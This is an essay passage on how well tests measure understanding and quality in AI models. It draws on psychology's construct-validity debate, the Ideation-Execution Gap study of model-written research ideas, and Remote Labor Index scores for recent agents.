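Understanding is hard to measure directly in people as well. Teachers reach sensible conclusions about who has understood a lesson without inspecting pupils' brains. Psychologists also study how people arrive at their answers. For example, Cronbach and Meehl mention a US Navy test of relative movement that was meant to measure one aptitude. An investigator found that it involved two, picturing things in space and mathematical reasoning.

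This reply is weaker for models than the comparison with pupils suggests. Teachers can assume that their pupils' minds work much like their own, and they have known many other pupils who gave the same answer and went on to use it correctly. Neither basis for judgment is safe with a language model, which can hold far more text in memory than any pupil. However, researchers can experiment on a model's internal state, which no teacher could do to a pupil. Cost and technique limit these experiments, but nothing rules them out in principle.

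### Imperfect measures can still predict

Tests can still be useful despite these difficulties, since people make useful decisions with poor measures all the time. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Low standards in psychology don't justify low standards elsewhere, but anyone who rejects every test of models for lacking a full validation would have to reject many tests of people too.

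A test can be useful without a very high correlation with what people want. If test scores and real quality both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.5, the higher-scoring of two models is the better one two times in three. This rises to about four times in five when the correlation is 0.8.

These odds hold for models not trained on the test. Training changes the correlation, as the example with three answers showed. A measure good enough to choose between finished models may therefore be much too weak to use as a reward.

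### Research ideas before and after the work

Some qualities become apparent only later. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University, experts rated research ideas written by a language model as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. But someone reading a proposal can only guess whether a novel idea will work.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either an expert or a model. Each participant spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

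Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality all fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the model's ideas went to weaker researchers. Something that raised the first ratings of the model's proposals evidently did not hold up when researchers ran the experiments.

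The study is small and covers only language processing, where researchers can try out an idea in a few weeks. The final verdicts were still opinions, though reviewers had results by then. The ideas also came from a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence of how good ideas from late-2026 models are. It is better evidence about the raters, who were experts and had the full proposals.

The obvious remedy is to wait for the outcome, but that takes an enormous amount of work. These 43 verdicts took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work. At that rate, a training run like Mahmoud's, with about a million answers, would need 100 million hours, or some 50,000 years of full-time work. AI agents may come to do much of that work, but some outcomes can't be hurried. If it takes twenty years to learn a theory's worth, a developer who needs a reward today has to use a prediction.

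### Counting finished work

When outcomes arrive quickly, people can measure a broad quality without first breaking it into parts. For example, in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. A judge who can compare the two versions doesn't need a list of everything that can go wrong with such work, which rubrics tend to fail to provide.

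When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise in the top score is far too large to attribute to a change in the judges' taste. It also counts against the idea that models improve only where a program can check the answer.

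The index still depends on people's opinions of the finished work, and they could miss a hidden fault in a design. It would also be expensive to use as a reward, because someone has to compare every attempt with a professional's. And it measures whether the work is good, which is not quite the same as whether the model understood it. An agent might produce a sound floor plan by adapting one of thousands it has seen. That is enough for a client who only wants the house built. To find out whether the agent understands buildings, the client would have to commission another plan, for a steep plot or under an unfamiliar building code, and see whether the design changes in the right places.
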